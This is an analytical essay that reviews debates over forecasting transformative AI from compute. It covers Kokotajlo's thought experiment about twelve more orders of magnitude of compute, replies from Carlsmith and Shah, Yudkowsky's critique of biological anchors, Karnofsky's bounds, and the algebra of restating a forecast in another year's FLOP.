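In Neuromorph, researchers would scan a brain, fill in the missing details at random in a biologically plausible way, and run the result for a simulated year. With a detailed model of each neuron, this would take about 10^25 FLOP. They would have enough compute to run 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, adjusting the simulation with each generation.

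### From 99% to 90%, and lower

Kokotajlo expected every one of these projects to produce something transformative within five years. His own reasoning gave a probability of 99%, which he lowered to 90% out of caution and respect for people who disagreed. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%, which he estimated by measuring the report's graph with a ruler. At the time, he could imagine all five failing only if transformative AI needed some special mental structure that only a blind search even larger than Crystal Nights could find.

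A probability as high as 99% depends heavily on the projects failing for different reasons. If five projects each had an independent 60% chance of success, all five would fail only about 1% of the time. But OmegaStar and GPT-7 both rely on large networks continuing to improve with size, so both could fail if that improvement stopped.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged this by listing ways a trillion-fold increase might not be enough. GPT models' performance had followed a steady trend over about five orders of magnitude, but it might level off over the next five for reasons nobody yet understood. He gave a 20% chance that this would happen within six orders of magnitude. If it did, he thought GPT-7 would probably fail, with a chance of perhaps 80%, and OmegaStar probably would too. He had also heard a worry that larger game-playing networks might perform worse, because the signal that corrects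 a network during training can fade as it passes through many layers.

The other three projects depend less on these trends, but the case for them is weaker. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked why nobody had yet succeeded with Neuromorph on the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's own figures, simulating a hundred generations of a hundred worms for a day each would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about $3 of computing. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to imitate per neuron than people, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons individually. Shah replied that even a task a hundred times harder would cost only $300. He expected the real obstacle to be the number of unspecified details, such as how the neurons connect and how signals enter the brain. He thought that guessing at these details would produce gibberish and that searching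 through all the possibilities would take too much compute.

Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five but still gave it more than a 50% chance. Shah's objection seems stronger than the reply, because the experiment needs little compute, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain its failure.

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra used, assessed the projects in his reply to Kokotajlo's review of a report on AI risk, published in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021). His slightly different target was AI with advanced skills that makes plans and understands its own strategic position. He gave scaled-up language models such as GPT-7 a 35% chance of reaching it within 10^35 FLOP. If they failed, he gave OmegaStar's kind of training a 40% chance, which adds 26 percentage points. If both failed, he gave everything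 else a 10% chance, which adds another four points and brings the total to 65%.

Carlsmith stressed that he was making these numbers up as he went. The procedure is still better than judging the five projects separately, because each failure lowers the probability that the next project succeeds. Kokotajlo said that 65% was not crazy and that his own figure was more like 80% to 90%.

### What a lower requirement does to the date

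These differences in probability change the forecast substantially. Suppose someone gives 10^35 FLOP an 80% chance of being enough instead of 50%, and raises all the probabilities below that point in proportion. The date to which Cotra gave a 30% probability then gets 48%, which makes it roughly the new median. Kokotajlo read that date off Cotra's spreadsheet as a little after 2040, about ten years before the original median.

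In a comment on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, he rejected the objection that the essay's argument matters only if compute will soon increase a trillion-fold. The essay is only about how much compute transformative AI would require with 2020 knowledge, and the date comes from a separate projection like Cotra's.

The proportional adjustment is more doubtful. Someone can become convinced that a trillion-fold increase would be enough without becoming any more confident that a million-fold one would be. One critic illustrated the problem with two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second coin is heads and 3 if it is tails. The probabilities start at 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then see that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and redistributing its 25% proportionally would raise the chance of a 1 to two thirds. But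 the chance is still one half, because the second coin doesn't affect the first.

Kokotajlo conceded that his evidence might be stronger for some amounts of compute than for others. But he thought that anyone who gives an 80% chance that twelve more orders of magnitude would suffice should give at least 50% to nine and 25% to six. A steeper drop would require knowing fairly precisely how much compute is needed. This is a reasonable check on overconfidence, but it cannot replace an argument about the smaller amounts.

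Carlsmith's answers show how much the smaller amounts of compute matter to near-term forecasts. He gave a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough, and about a 20% chance that the AI he had in mind would exist by 2030, which he had lowered to allow for the time needed to hire people, gather data and make the training work. Kokotajlo gave 50% for 2030.

### Where scaling ends and searching begins

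Shah makes a narrower claim, which does not depend on any particular amount of compute. In a 2022 discussion of Gato, a DeepMind network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, he said that some "obscene amount of compute" would have produced transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Researchers would also need the right data, whatever that turned out to be, and some engineering to use the compute effectively. He meant work such as tuning the settings of a training run, not anything on the scale of inventing the transformer.

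This is feasibility in principle, with a limit on how much researchers may invent. It also implies less about dates than one might expect. Shah thought his median should be around 2045, partly because he expected that making AI systems reliable enough to deploy would take a lot of work.

Kokotajlo had understood "scaling up 2020 algorithms" more strictly, as methods that would work with up to about twelve orders of magnitude more compute, because he regarded most of the routes in Cotra's report that needed more than that as searches for a new algorithm. Shah disagreed and counted the short, medium and long horizons all as scaling, because in each case researchers train a neural network by known methods and only the length of the task changes.

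Their discussion of evolution clarifies what Shah counts as scaling. Shah would include putting many neural networks into a shared virtual world and improving them by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts each parameter to reduce error, since this applies a known training method to a larger problem. But suppose researchers wrote a long string of numbers, like DNA, that specifies how to build a brain, then changed it at random and kept the changes that helped. Shah would not call that scaling up the algorithms of 2020, since the process may end with a way of learning that nobody knew at the start.

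Shah was not confident that either would work with 10^41 FLOP. He was sure that a complete physical simulation of a planet with bacteria on it would eventually produce intelligence, but it would take vastly more compute, and nobody would know how to set up the starting conditions. His claim about 2020 algorithms therefore differs from the near-truism that unlimited compute could recreate life on Earth.

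OmegaStar and the training of GPT-7 count as scaling by Shah's standard. Crystal Nights is a search, because Kokotajlo gives its creatures a virtual genome that encodes their bodies and minds. Neuromorph also looks more like a search, since the rules governing its neurons can change from one generation to the next. Kokotajlo's 90% covers all of these, so it is not his probability for scaling alone. But in Carlsmith's estimate, scaling accounts for 61 of the 65 percentage points.

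Existing methods are harder to separate from new ones in this scenario because researchers have nearly five years to work with their new computers, and because it starts in 2016, a year before the transformer was invented. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, commented that the extra compute would probably be more productive if people used it to discover better network designs and learning rules automatically. He expected learned learning algorithms to outperform the ones people design, much as learned features had outperformed hand-made ones. If he is right, the scenario could well produce transformative AI by 2020, but it might do so with methods that nobody had in the real 2020.

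Even plain scaling requires more than a larger computer. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), it works only when many components work well together. The essay compares a model to a telescope, in which a wider aperture improves the picture only if enough light arrives and the instrument's internal noise is low. When a network stops improving because one component is faulty, the repair could require only a changed setting, or it could require a new idea. Shah's claim allows for a changed setting but not a new idea, and we may not know which is needed until someone has made the repair.

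Carlsmith raised a related problem with the phrase "today's techniques". It can mean that nobody finds a major new secret, or that nobody even does the ordinary work of running experiments and building on the results. On the second reading, hardly any method scales. Shah's wording fits the first reading, which is more useful because it allows the ordinary work, but it does not specify how many small improvements add up to a new algorithm.

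### The challenge from earlier eras

Carlsmith also suspected that the thought experiment was persuasive partly because a trillion feels like a very large number. He wanted to see how the same reasoning would have looked in earlier eras, without hindsight, and what probability a forecaster of the time should have given to each millionfold increase in the largest AI experiment. If that probability would always have been high, Kokotajlo's 90% is little evidence about 2020 in particular.

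Carlsmith did not treat this as a refutation. He allowed that the reasoning might have been sound in earlier eras too, and he thought the present differed in several ways, including the many recent successes and the measured returns to scaling.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that a trillion did not feel like anything to him, which was why he had described concrete projects. His underlying argument was an extrapolation from larger models, which had been improving predictably and gaining new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples. He admitted that he had not yet spelled this argument out, even to his own satisfaction.

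He also conceded that two of the projects, Neuromorph and Skunkworks, did badly on Carlsmith's test. People in earlier eras could have proposed either one with about as much justification, so he said they added only a little to the total. His argument therefore depends mostly on OmegaStar and GPT-7, with Crystal Nights as a possible fallback.

For those, Kokotajlo's main reply was that forecasters before about 2010 had no scaling trends to extrapolate. He thought that if someone had sent a description of Amp(GPT-7) back to that year, leading experts would have doubted that it could even produce grammatical English, and might not have understood why its size was worth mentioning. By 2015 developers were building larger and larger models, and an unusually perceptive observer could have noticed that the larger ones were better. He could imagine his method starting to give early dates from then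 on.

This is a good defence of the method against the charge that it would have raised a false alarm in every decade, but it does not show that earlier networks would have failed. A trend can exist before anyone measures it, and the imagined experts of 2010 would have been badly wrong about a large transformer's grammar. So 2015 is the first year in which someone could have had good grounds for the belief. Whether the belief would have been true of the methods of 2010 or 1990 depends on how those methods behave at scale, and experiments on older architectures are better evidence about that than the opinions of the time.

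Kokotajlo's second reply is that before 2010, the compute used for AI training grew only at about the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips. Even a forecaster who was 80% sure that a trillion-fold increase would be enough would have expected compute to grow by only one or two orders of magnitude per decade, rather than five or six, so the whole increase would take 60 to 120 years. Abram Demski, another safety researcher, questioned how much faster compute would grow after 2020. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the pace, his reply explains only why the date would have looked distant. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the methods of 2010 might have sufficed.

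Kokotajlo's remaining reply is that the 2020s were unusually likely to bring major advances because training runs would pass from about 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP and networks would reach 10^14 to 10^16 artificial synapses, roughly the size of a human brain. This reply at least concerns the systems themselves and not what people believed about them. If a network needs to be about as large as a brain to do what a brain does, the small networks of 1990 would have failed however well their designers understood them.

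Earlier networks would have failed because they were small, and the thought experiment removes that limitation. If the largest training run of some earlier year used 10^15 FLOP, a trillion-fold increase would have taken it to 10^27, beyond Kokotajlo's range. Researchers that year could also have built a brain-sized network. The comparison with the brain helps explain why real progress came in the 2020s and not the 1990s, but it gives no reason to think that a brain-sized network would have learned less with the methods of 1990 than with those of 2020.

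## The view that such dates are arbitrary

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagree about how much compute the methods of 2020 would have needed, but both think the amount is worth estimating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, thinks such estimates are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. He argues that the date depends mostly on what researchers have yet to discover, which nobody can put on a graph.

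Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he wrote nearly all of his opponents' lines. They include "OpenPhil", an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy, an imagined Hans Moravec of 1988, and Humbali, an invented character who keeps urging Yudkowsky to be less confident. Their lines show which objections Yudkowsky expected, but they are not evidence of what anyone actually argued. For example, the OpenPhil character announces a "Very Serious report", whereas Cotra presented the real report as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

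### Three factors, only one of them measurable

In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available in each year
- how much researchers know about cognition and algorithms in each year
- how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge

Computing power has followed a steady trend, which is why Moravec could project it so well. Nobody has a comparable measure of knowledge, and Yudkowsky considers the obvious candidates, such as the number of published papers, rather silly. He thinks we know almost nothing about how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge.

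Let K(t) be what researchers know in year t, and let N(K) be the computing power that AGI needs given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when C(t) ≥ N(K(t)). Cotra's condition, C(t) × A(t) ≥ R, is the special case in which N(K(t)) = R / A(t). It replaces two unknown functions with one number and one rate of improvement, and Yudkowsky sees no good grounds for either.

He does accept that the available hardware will eventually meet the requirement for AGI. Hardware keeps growing, and the requirement keeps falling because researchers seldom lose knowledge once they have it. These trends are enough to predict that AGI will come, but not when.

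Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true, and someone estimates that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190. They conclude that the danger begins in 15 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 200 is invented. Yudkowsky thinks that combining several such figures, each with a wide margin of error, would not improve the answer.

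A forecaster could reply that probability distributions are meant for this kind of ignorance. Yudkowsky partly agrees, granting that anyone who makes plans treats some dates as likelier than others and that his own behaviour implies a median well before 2050. But he regards such probabilities as intuitive and not very good, and doubts that most people will get more than two years' warning. He points out that some people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, yet two years before each appeared, others were still saying it was fifty years away. His dispute with Cotra is therefore mainly about whether a calculation like Cotra's should change a person's probability distribution, and less about whether to have one.

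### Operations and watts

Yudkowsky separately rejects deriving the requirement R from biology. He argues that if matching the brain's consumption of a resource were a valid way to forecast AI, it should work for energy as well as for operations. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI should also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once we can supply a computer with that much power.

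The energy version seems absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Neurons use energy from food to pump ions across their membranes, while transistors interrupt an electric current. We know much less about how a brain uses its operations, and nothing about how the first AGI will use them. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison of operations seems more sensible only because of this ignorance. He expects we would find differences just as large if we learned the details.

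A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to perform an enormous number of operations in parallel. A fast processor can carry out a thousand parallel operations one after another, but a slow parallel machine cannot always carry out a thousand sequential operations at once, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. Some tasks that take a brain a great many operations should therefore take a computer few. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really knew how could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain does.

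Yudkowsky also estimated that the brain's computation is half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. A commenter disputed this by pointing out that cells copy DNA at close to the physical limit. Another replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant, since what matters is how much intelligence a brain gets from each operation. The reply seems right, but it also means that Yudkowsky's figure does little to support his argument.

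Yudkowsky raises the same objection to estimates based on evolution. He recalls that in about 2006 someone on the internet calculated that evolution had used around 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought the number absurdly large and irrelevant, because researchers designing a program work nothing like natural selection.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander parodies this kind of forecast. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that ships will too, once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths were doubling roughly every 18 years. The scientist puts the Moon's diameter at 350 kilometres, about a tenth of the true figure. Ships must then become 1,750 times longer, which takes 10.8 doublings and gives a date of 2052, the same as Cotra's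 median. The scientist is wrong because space travel depends on working out how to build a rocket, not on the size of ships.

Alexander also points out that compute, unlike watts or ship lengths, can substitute for understanding if there is enough of it. Someone with no idea how to design a mind could, with enough computation, rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. This makes compute a reasonable resource to measure, but the argument supports only a very high upper limit on how much AGI will need. It gives no reason to expect that AGI will need about as many operations as a brain.

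### New methods are not faster old methods

Yudkowsky next criticizes the multiplier A, which represents all progress in algorithms as a reduction in the compute required. He argues that the history of AI does not look like one method needing steadily less compute.

When Moravec wrote in 1988, AI researchers mostly wrote a program and ran it. A chess program searched through possible moves, and needed at most some trial games to adjust how it valued the pieces. In the dialogue, the OpenPhil character finds it obvious that Moravec should have allowed for the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replies that this is hindsight, because the idea of using millions of times more computation to train a system than to run it became standard only after deep learning took over.

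Even methods that relied on large amounts of data used compute differently. The leading entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models of about half a dozen kinds. According to Yudkowsky, the team didn't train one large model, as one might today, because there was no standard way to get better results by using far more compute. Wider neural networks helped little, and deeper ones did not work. If that was a limit of the methods and not just of how people used them, R had no finite value in 2007, and AGI was not feasible even in principle with that year's algorithms.

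Yudkowsky expects more changes of this kind. He expects AGI to come from a method that uses compute in some other way, and that may include large components that are not neural networks, rather than from training Cotra's brain-sized network more efficiently.

The OpenPhil character answers that the model already allows for better algorithms, since it assumes that the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. The rate is Cotra's, although Yudkowsky wrote the line. He then tests the rate on the past. If compute needs halve every h years, a method that is n years older needs 2^(n/h) times as much compute to do the same thing. Yudkowsky takes this to imply that people could:

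- train a network that predates the transformer, and uses no other technique invented after 2017, to GPT-2's level with only about twice GPT-2's compute
- play Go at a professional level using the technology of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016

He adds that methods from before deep learning should be able to reproduce any feat of deep learning from 2021 with about fifty times as much compute. The table compares his figures with the formula's.

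| Comparison | Gap in years | Halving every 3 years | Halving every 2 years | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with methods of 2017 | 2 | 1.6 times | 2 times | about 2 |
| AlphaGo with methods of 2006 | 10 | 10 times | 32 times | 8 to 16 |
| Deep learning of 2021 with methods of 2006 | 15 | 32 times | 180 times | about 50 |

Yudkowsky's figures follow from the rate to within a factor of two or three. He cites no experiments showing that the implications are false, and evidently expects readers to find them implausible. When the OpenPhil character insists that its model fits the past very well, Yudkowsky asks how, then leaves the answer blank, noting that he cannot predict it.

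In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Cotra replied that she thought a team of good researchers could have matched GPT's performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's several years earlier with significantly more. Another commenter suggested that the halving time was only an average, and that progress would be much faster on some tasks than on others. This is a sensible defence of the average, but it means that no single multiplier applies to every task. A forecaster then has to know how fast progress will be on transformative AI in particular, which nobody has yet built.

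Alexander reads the argument as a complaint that Cotra allowed for ordinary progress but not for new paradigms. Cotra's report did distinguish steady improvement from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible training task feasible, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. But the halving time comes from data on steady improvement, and a breakthrough of that kind has no halving time because it changes R from infinite to finite.

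### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky is also suspicious because the forecast fits a generalisation by the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI will arrive thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's 2020 report gave a rounded median of 2050. Yudkowsky suggests that a forecaster with enough adjustable inputs will end up at whatever number of years away feels reasonable, and he jokes that the halving time for algorithms must be one of the inputs that made this possible.

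The OpenPhil character objects that the match could be a coincidence. The famous examples also fit Platt's law only loosely. The novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but he cited Platt's law in the same speech, so Yudkowsky suspects the number was partly a joke. Vinge said more carefully that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts 22 years for Moravec and 22 for Kurzweil, but those figures use their dates for hardware. Moravec's own heading about human equivalence gives 40. Yudkowsky's forecast as a teenager in 1999 was for 2020, which was 21 years away.

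A larger sample gives a mixed result. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, drew Platt's line through past predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts, and at first it seemed to fit well. Karnofsky objected that a proper trend line would look different, so Barnett ran a regression, and the law no longer fitted very well. It looked better after he left out every prediction of a date after 2100, a choice he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. Alexander also tried a weaker version of the law, that the average forecast moves back by about a year every year. This seemed roughly true between 1960 and the present, but not clearly true after 1980.

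Commenters disagreed about how much the law matters. Kokotajlo thought it was important evidence. He argued that if forecasts usually landed ten or sixty years away, there would be less reason to suspect that Cotra's sense of what sounds reasonable had influenced her inputs. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky could drop the law without changing any of his other arguments.

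Shimi seems right about the structure of the argument. The law gives us a reason to check for bias, and Cotra's inputs were flexible enough to allow it. But a forecast that puts the date thirty years away can still be correct, and we cannot tell from the law which input is wrong.

### Three separate objections

People who call these dates arbitrary may be making any of three objections, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

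- **The unit is undefined.** If no amount of compute would make the methods of 2020 work, there is no such thing as the number of 2020 FLOP that transformative AI needs.
- **The requirement is unknown.** The number exists, but nobody can estimate it well enough to be useful.
- **The method is unreliable.** Forecasts made in this way tend to be wrong, even when each step looks sensible.

Yudkowsky's three factors and his comparison with watts are mainly about the unknown requirement. The thirty-years charge is about reliability. In his backtest, Yudkowsky also raises the problem of the unit by asking whether there is any fixed conversion rate between old and new methods, but others pursued that problem further.

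### Whether a 2020 FLOP means anything

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, began the discussion in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* by defending forecasts based on compute. He argued that compute deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. He added that some progress in software results from better hardware.

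Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, did not see how this could pass some obvious tests. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, a classic method of searching game moves, could match AlphaGo with any sane advantage in compute, and whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that rearranged its users' sentences by simple rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any size.

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that each algorithm has a range within which adding compute helps, and that returns fall off steeply beyond it. Within the small range where an old algorithm works, a new one may do only slightly better, perhaps as if it had ten times the compute, although Xu stressed that this figure was only illustrative. In Xu's account, new algorithms help mainly by extending the range, so that performance can keep rising as compute grows.

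This explains why Eliza cannot match GPT-3, but it makes the unit harder to define. Suppose an old method stops improving at 10^20 FLOP, while a new one keeps improving up to 10^24. We can say how many FLOP the old method needs to match one FLOP of the new method at any level of performance both can reach, but this ratio does not exist above the old method's best performance.

Kosoy noticed that Xu's account also assumes that performance follows one smooth curve as researchers move from each algorithm to its successor. Kosoy did not see why such different algorithms should share a curve. Kosoy thought the account could justify treating the brain as an upper limit, provided that evolution found no algorithm beyond researchers' reach. In Kosoy's view, it could not justify Cotra's neural-network estimates, which assume that a particular modern method still works at the size of a brain.

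Xu answered that a forecaster starts with a probability distribution over how many 2020 FLOP transformative AI needs. Algorithmic progress then makes each later FLOP worth a predictably growing number of 2020 FLOP. Xu argued that even if current algorithms run into diminishing returns, the next ones will be better by a predictable ratio. Xu conceded that the initial distribution could be as badly wrong as a 1950 estimate of how many watts transformative AI would need.

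Kosoy then asked what "2020-FLOP-equivalent" meant. If the algorithms of 2020 run into diminishing returns, they might need an enormous amount of compute to match a later algorithm, or might never match it. One could instead extrapolate the performance curve past the point the real algorithms can reach, but then one would need to know how much performance transformative AI requires, and there is no measure of AI's real-world ability equivalent to Elo ratings in chess.

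Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and pointed to his essay and Cotra's report for the term's meaning. Kosoy objected that the question had been what the term meant, not how much would be enough. Kokotajlo answered that the report defined the unit, and that whether the amount would be astronomical was a separate question. He did not put much weight on Cotra's neural-network estimates and thought the framework could work without them.

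The definition he had in mind is more elaborate than the usual summary. Cotra explained the full version in another comment:

1. A team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, sets out in a given year to solve a task.
2. It receives a sum of money, which may be more than exists in the whole world.
3. It can buy as much compute, data and low-skilled labour as it likes at that year's prices.
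4. It has a few years, perhaps two to five, to produce a program that solves the task.

The difficulty of the task in that year is the cost of the team's best plan. The compute requirement is the amount of compute the team would buy under that plan. For example, at the 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a plan to spend ten quadrillion dollars on compute would have a requirement of 10^33 FLOP. Cotra called the definition convoluted and said it was the best result of about ten hours' thought.

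This definition largely answers Kosoy's question about meaning, because it refers to what a team could achieve and does not require any particular algorithm to keep improving. If the networks of 2020 stopped improving, the team could spend its money on a search for something better, and the cost of the search would count towards the requirement. The definition also gives the multiplier A(t) a clear meaning, as the requirement for a team that starts in 2020 divided by the requirement for one that starts in year t. If no plan would work at any price, the requirement is infinite.

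This definition gives the requirement a definite meaning, but nobody can observe its value. No team will ever receive ten quadrillion dollars, and researchers can measure the multiplier only on other tasks, such as recognising images, and hope that it carries over.

It also makes the backtest harder to interpret. A team that started in 2006 with unlimited money would have had until 2011 at the latest to invent things, and might have worked out parts of deep learning in that time. This makes it more plausible that the team could have mastered Go with some amount of compute, but not that the amount would have been 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's. Cotra's own answer was "significantly more", with no exact ratio.

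### Whether an unknown requirement can still limit the date

On the unknown requirement, Holden Karnofsky replies that Cotra's model was meant to bound the date, and that critics who attack it for not pinpointing one have misunderstood its purpose.

Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with a climate forecast, which is meant to combine every major influence on temperature into a best guess. Her model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. It also assumes that developers will train one large model by brute trial and error on the hardest tasks, which Karnofsky considers unlikely. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, attract money and generate data. They would gradually take on broader work until some combination could automate enough of science to be transformative, so there may never be a single decisive training run.

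Karnofsky is therefore conceding much of what Yudkowsky says about how AGI will arrive. He still thinks the model limits what someone can reasonably believe about the date:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

According to the model, developers will be able to afford training runs by 2060 that are about as large as anyone has seriously suggested they might need. They will also have had about forty years to improve algorithms, collect data and remove other obstacles. Karnofsky says he would be mildly surprised if they had not succeeded by then. He would normally take that to mean a 60% to 65% probability of success, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks anyone who predicts something so dramatic bears a burden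 of proof. By 2100, developers could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed.

This is a good answer to the objection that the requirement is unknown, because an upper bound still holds if the real requirement is a million times smaller. It doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's doubt that larger networks would keep improving. Cotra's definition of the requirement helps Karnofsky somewhat with that doubt, because it allows the team to change its plan if large networks perform worse than expected.

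The reply is less convincing about early dates. Compute estimates can support the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive by a certain date, but not Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% on the probability that it arrives by 2036, since someone might at any point find a method that needs less compute. For that limit he relies on informal judgements, such as that 15 years may be too short to assemble the right data and that there is no particular reason to expect a new paradigm so soon.

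### Whether the method can be trusted

A bound is only useful if the method behind it is sound, and Yudkowsky's subtitle calls the method "The Trick That Never Works". One commenter thought that forecasts based on biology had done relatively well by the standards of their time, and objected that Yudkowsky had not named a method with a better record. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the dialogue appeared, answered that people can explain why a method fails without being able to describe a full replacement. That is true, but "never works" is a claim about the historical record, and the dialogue examines only a handful of forecasts.

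Karnofsky even treats Moravec's forecast as evidence for the method. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, he reasons, Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 was much closer than the view of the many people who thought it too remote to consider. This argument assumes that transformative AI will arrive about when Karnofsky expects, so it is not independent evidence that his method is reliable.

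Yudkowsky also believes that the method will usually overestimate the computation needed. It relies on the most efficient approach known today, while researchers look for more efficient ones and adopt those they find. He imagines a researcher in 1960 with an unlimited computer, who might have known no better plan than to evolve programs until a clever one appeared, which would have taken 10^43 operations. By 2020 researchers knew about gradient descent, which he thinks had reduced the number of operations by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects further discoveries to bring it closer to the number needed to run a single brain. He offers this correction as a slight improvement to a bad method, and warns against using it to calculate a date.

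The OpenPhil character sees a tension here. If Cotra's compute-heavy route would work, then its date is a soft upper bound, and the calculation is informative. If it might not work, AGI could require much more compute than Cotra thought, and there is no reason to expect the date to be too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair. He revises his position to say that biological estimates provide very little information about timing and, separately, that his own view of AI, which does not depend on those estimates, implies that Cotra's dates are too late.

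Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the claim about direction is the harder one to defend from history, because Moravec expected AI too early. A new paradigm could also need more compute than the old one, as deep learning did.

Yudkowsky reasoned that deep learning would either succeed well before 2050 or leave researchers enough time to find something better. Astral Codex Ten found that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by 2026. Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but they became plausible because existing methods improved faster than Cotra had forecast.

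## Whether the choice of reference year changes the answer

Algebra can settle part of the complaint that 2020 is an arbitrary year. If we restate a forecast in another year's FLOP, the predicted date stays the same in the simplest case.

### Restating a forecast in another year's FLOP

Suppose a forecaster takes 2020 as the reference year and expects transformative AI in the first year t when

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R

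Suppose algorithms became k times more efficient between 2015 and 2020, so that one FLOP with 2020 methods achieves as much as k FLOP with 2015 methods. Suppose also that k is the same for small and enormous training runs.

If the forecaster switches to 2015 as the reference year, each later FLOP is worth k times as many units as before. The multiplier therefore becomes k × A(t), and the requirement becomes k × R. The condition is now

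C(t) × k × A(t) ≥ k × R

and k cancels. Any year that satisfies one inequality satisfies the other, so the date can't change.

In the invented example that gave a date of 2028, R was 10^30 FLOP and algorithms became ten times more efficient every four years. If they had improved at that rate since 2015, k would be about 18. The requirement would rise to 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP in 2015 units, and the multiplier for 2028 would rise from 100 to about 1,800. The 10^28 physical FLOP that developers can afford in 2028 would again be just enough, so the date would still be 2028.

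*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses a scale with an arbitrary zero. Its statistical model predicts a score from the gap between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande, which doesn't imply that AI capability began with that benchmark.

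The proof requires the forecaster to convert everything to the same reference year. Epoch AI states its requirement in 2023 FLOP and Cotra states hers in 2020 FLOP, so comparing them requires adjusting for three years of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's model also limits how far algorithms can improve beyond their 2023 level, typically to about five orders of magnitude. If someone moved the reference year to 2013 without raising that limit, progress from 2013 to 2023 would use up most of it, and the forecast date would be too late.

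Making a new estimate is also different from restating an old one. Someone who applied Cotra's guess of ten times the brain's computation to the designs of 2015 would get the same R but could count five more years of algorithmic progress towards it. In the invented example, this would make the forecast date 20 months earlier. The two forecasts would differ because they are based on incompatible guesses about how good each year's designs were.

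### When one multiplier is not enough

The cancellation works only if k is the same for runs of every size, but some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a new method that is twice as efficient as the old one at about 10^15 FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at about 10^25.

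Suppose transformative AI needs 10^25 FLOP with the new method and 10^28 with the old one. A forecaster who has compared the two methods only in small runs will think that k is 2. This mistake might not affect the forecast date. If the forecaster doubles 10^25 to get the old method's requirement, the result is far too low, but the forecaster also uses 2 as the multiplier for effective compute, so the two errors cancel and the date is right.

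The forecast goes wrong if the forecaster estimates the old method's requirement separately, perhaps by extrapolating how older networks improved with size, and correctly gets 10^28 FLOP. Dividing by 2 then gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the new method, which is 500 times too much. If the compute developers can afford grows tenfold every two years, the predicted date will be more than five years too late.

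A forecaster who knew the gain at every scale could avoid this by converting each run with the gain for its size. As long as larger runs always convert to more old-method compute, the same run will meet the requirement in either unit. Scale-dependence therefore doesn't make the true date depend on the reference year, but it does make it unsafe to convert between years with a single yearly rate, as forecasts like Cotra's do.

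An extreme case shows how badly a single rate can mislead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare the usual formula, in which capability is A × T, with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the second formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 10. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100. If T rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. Someone who measures algorithms by dividing capability by compute will think that they have improved tenfold, although nobody has invented anything.

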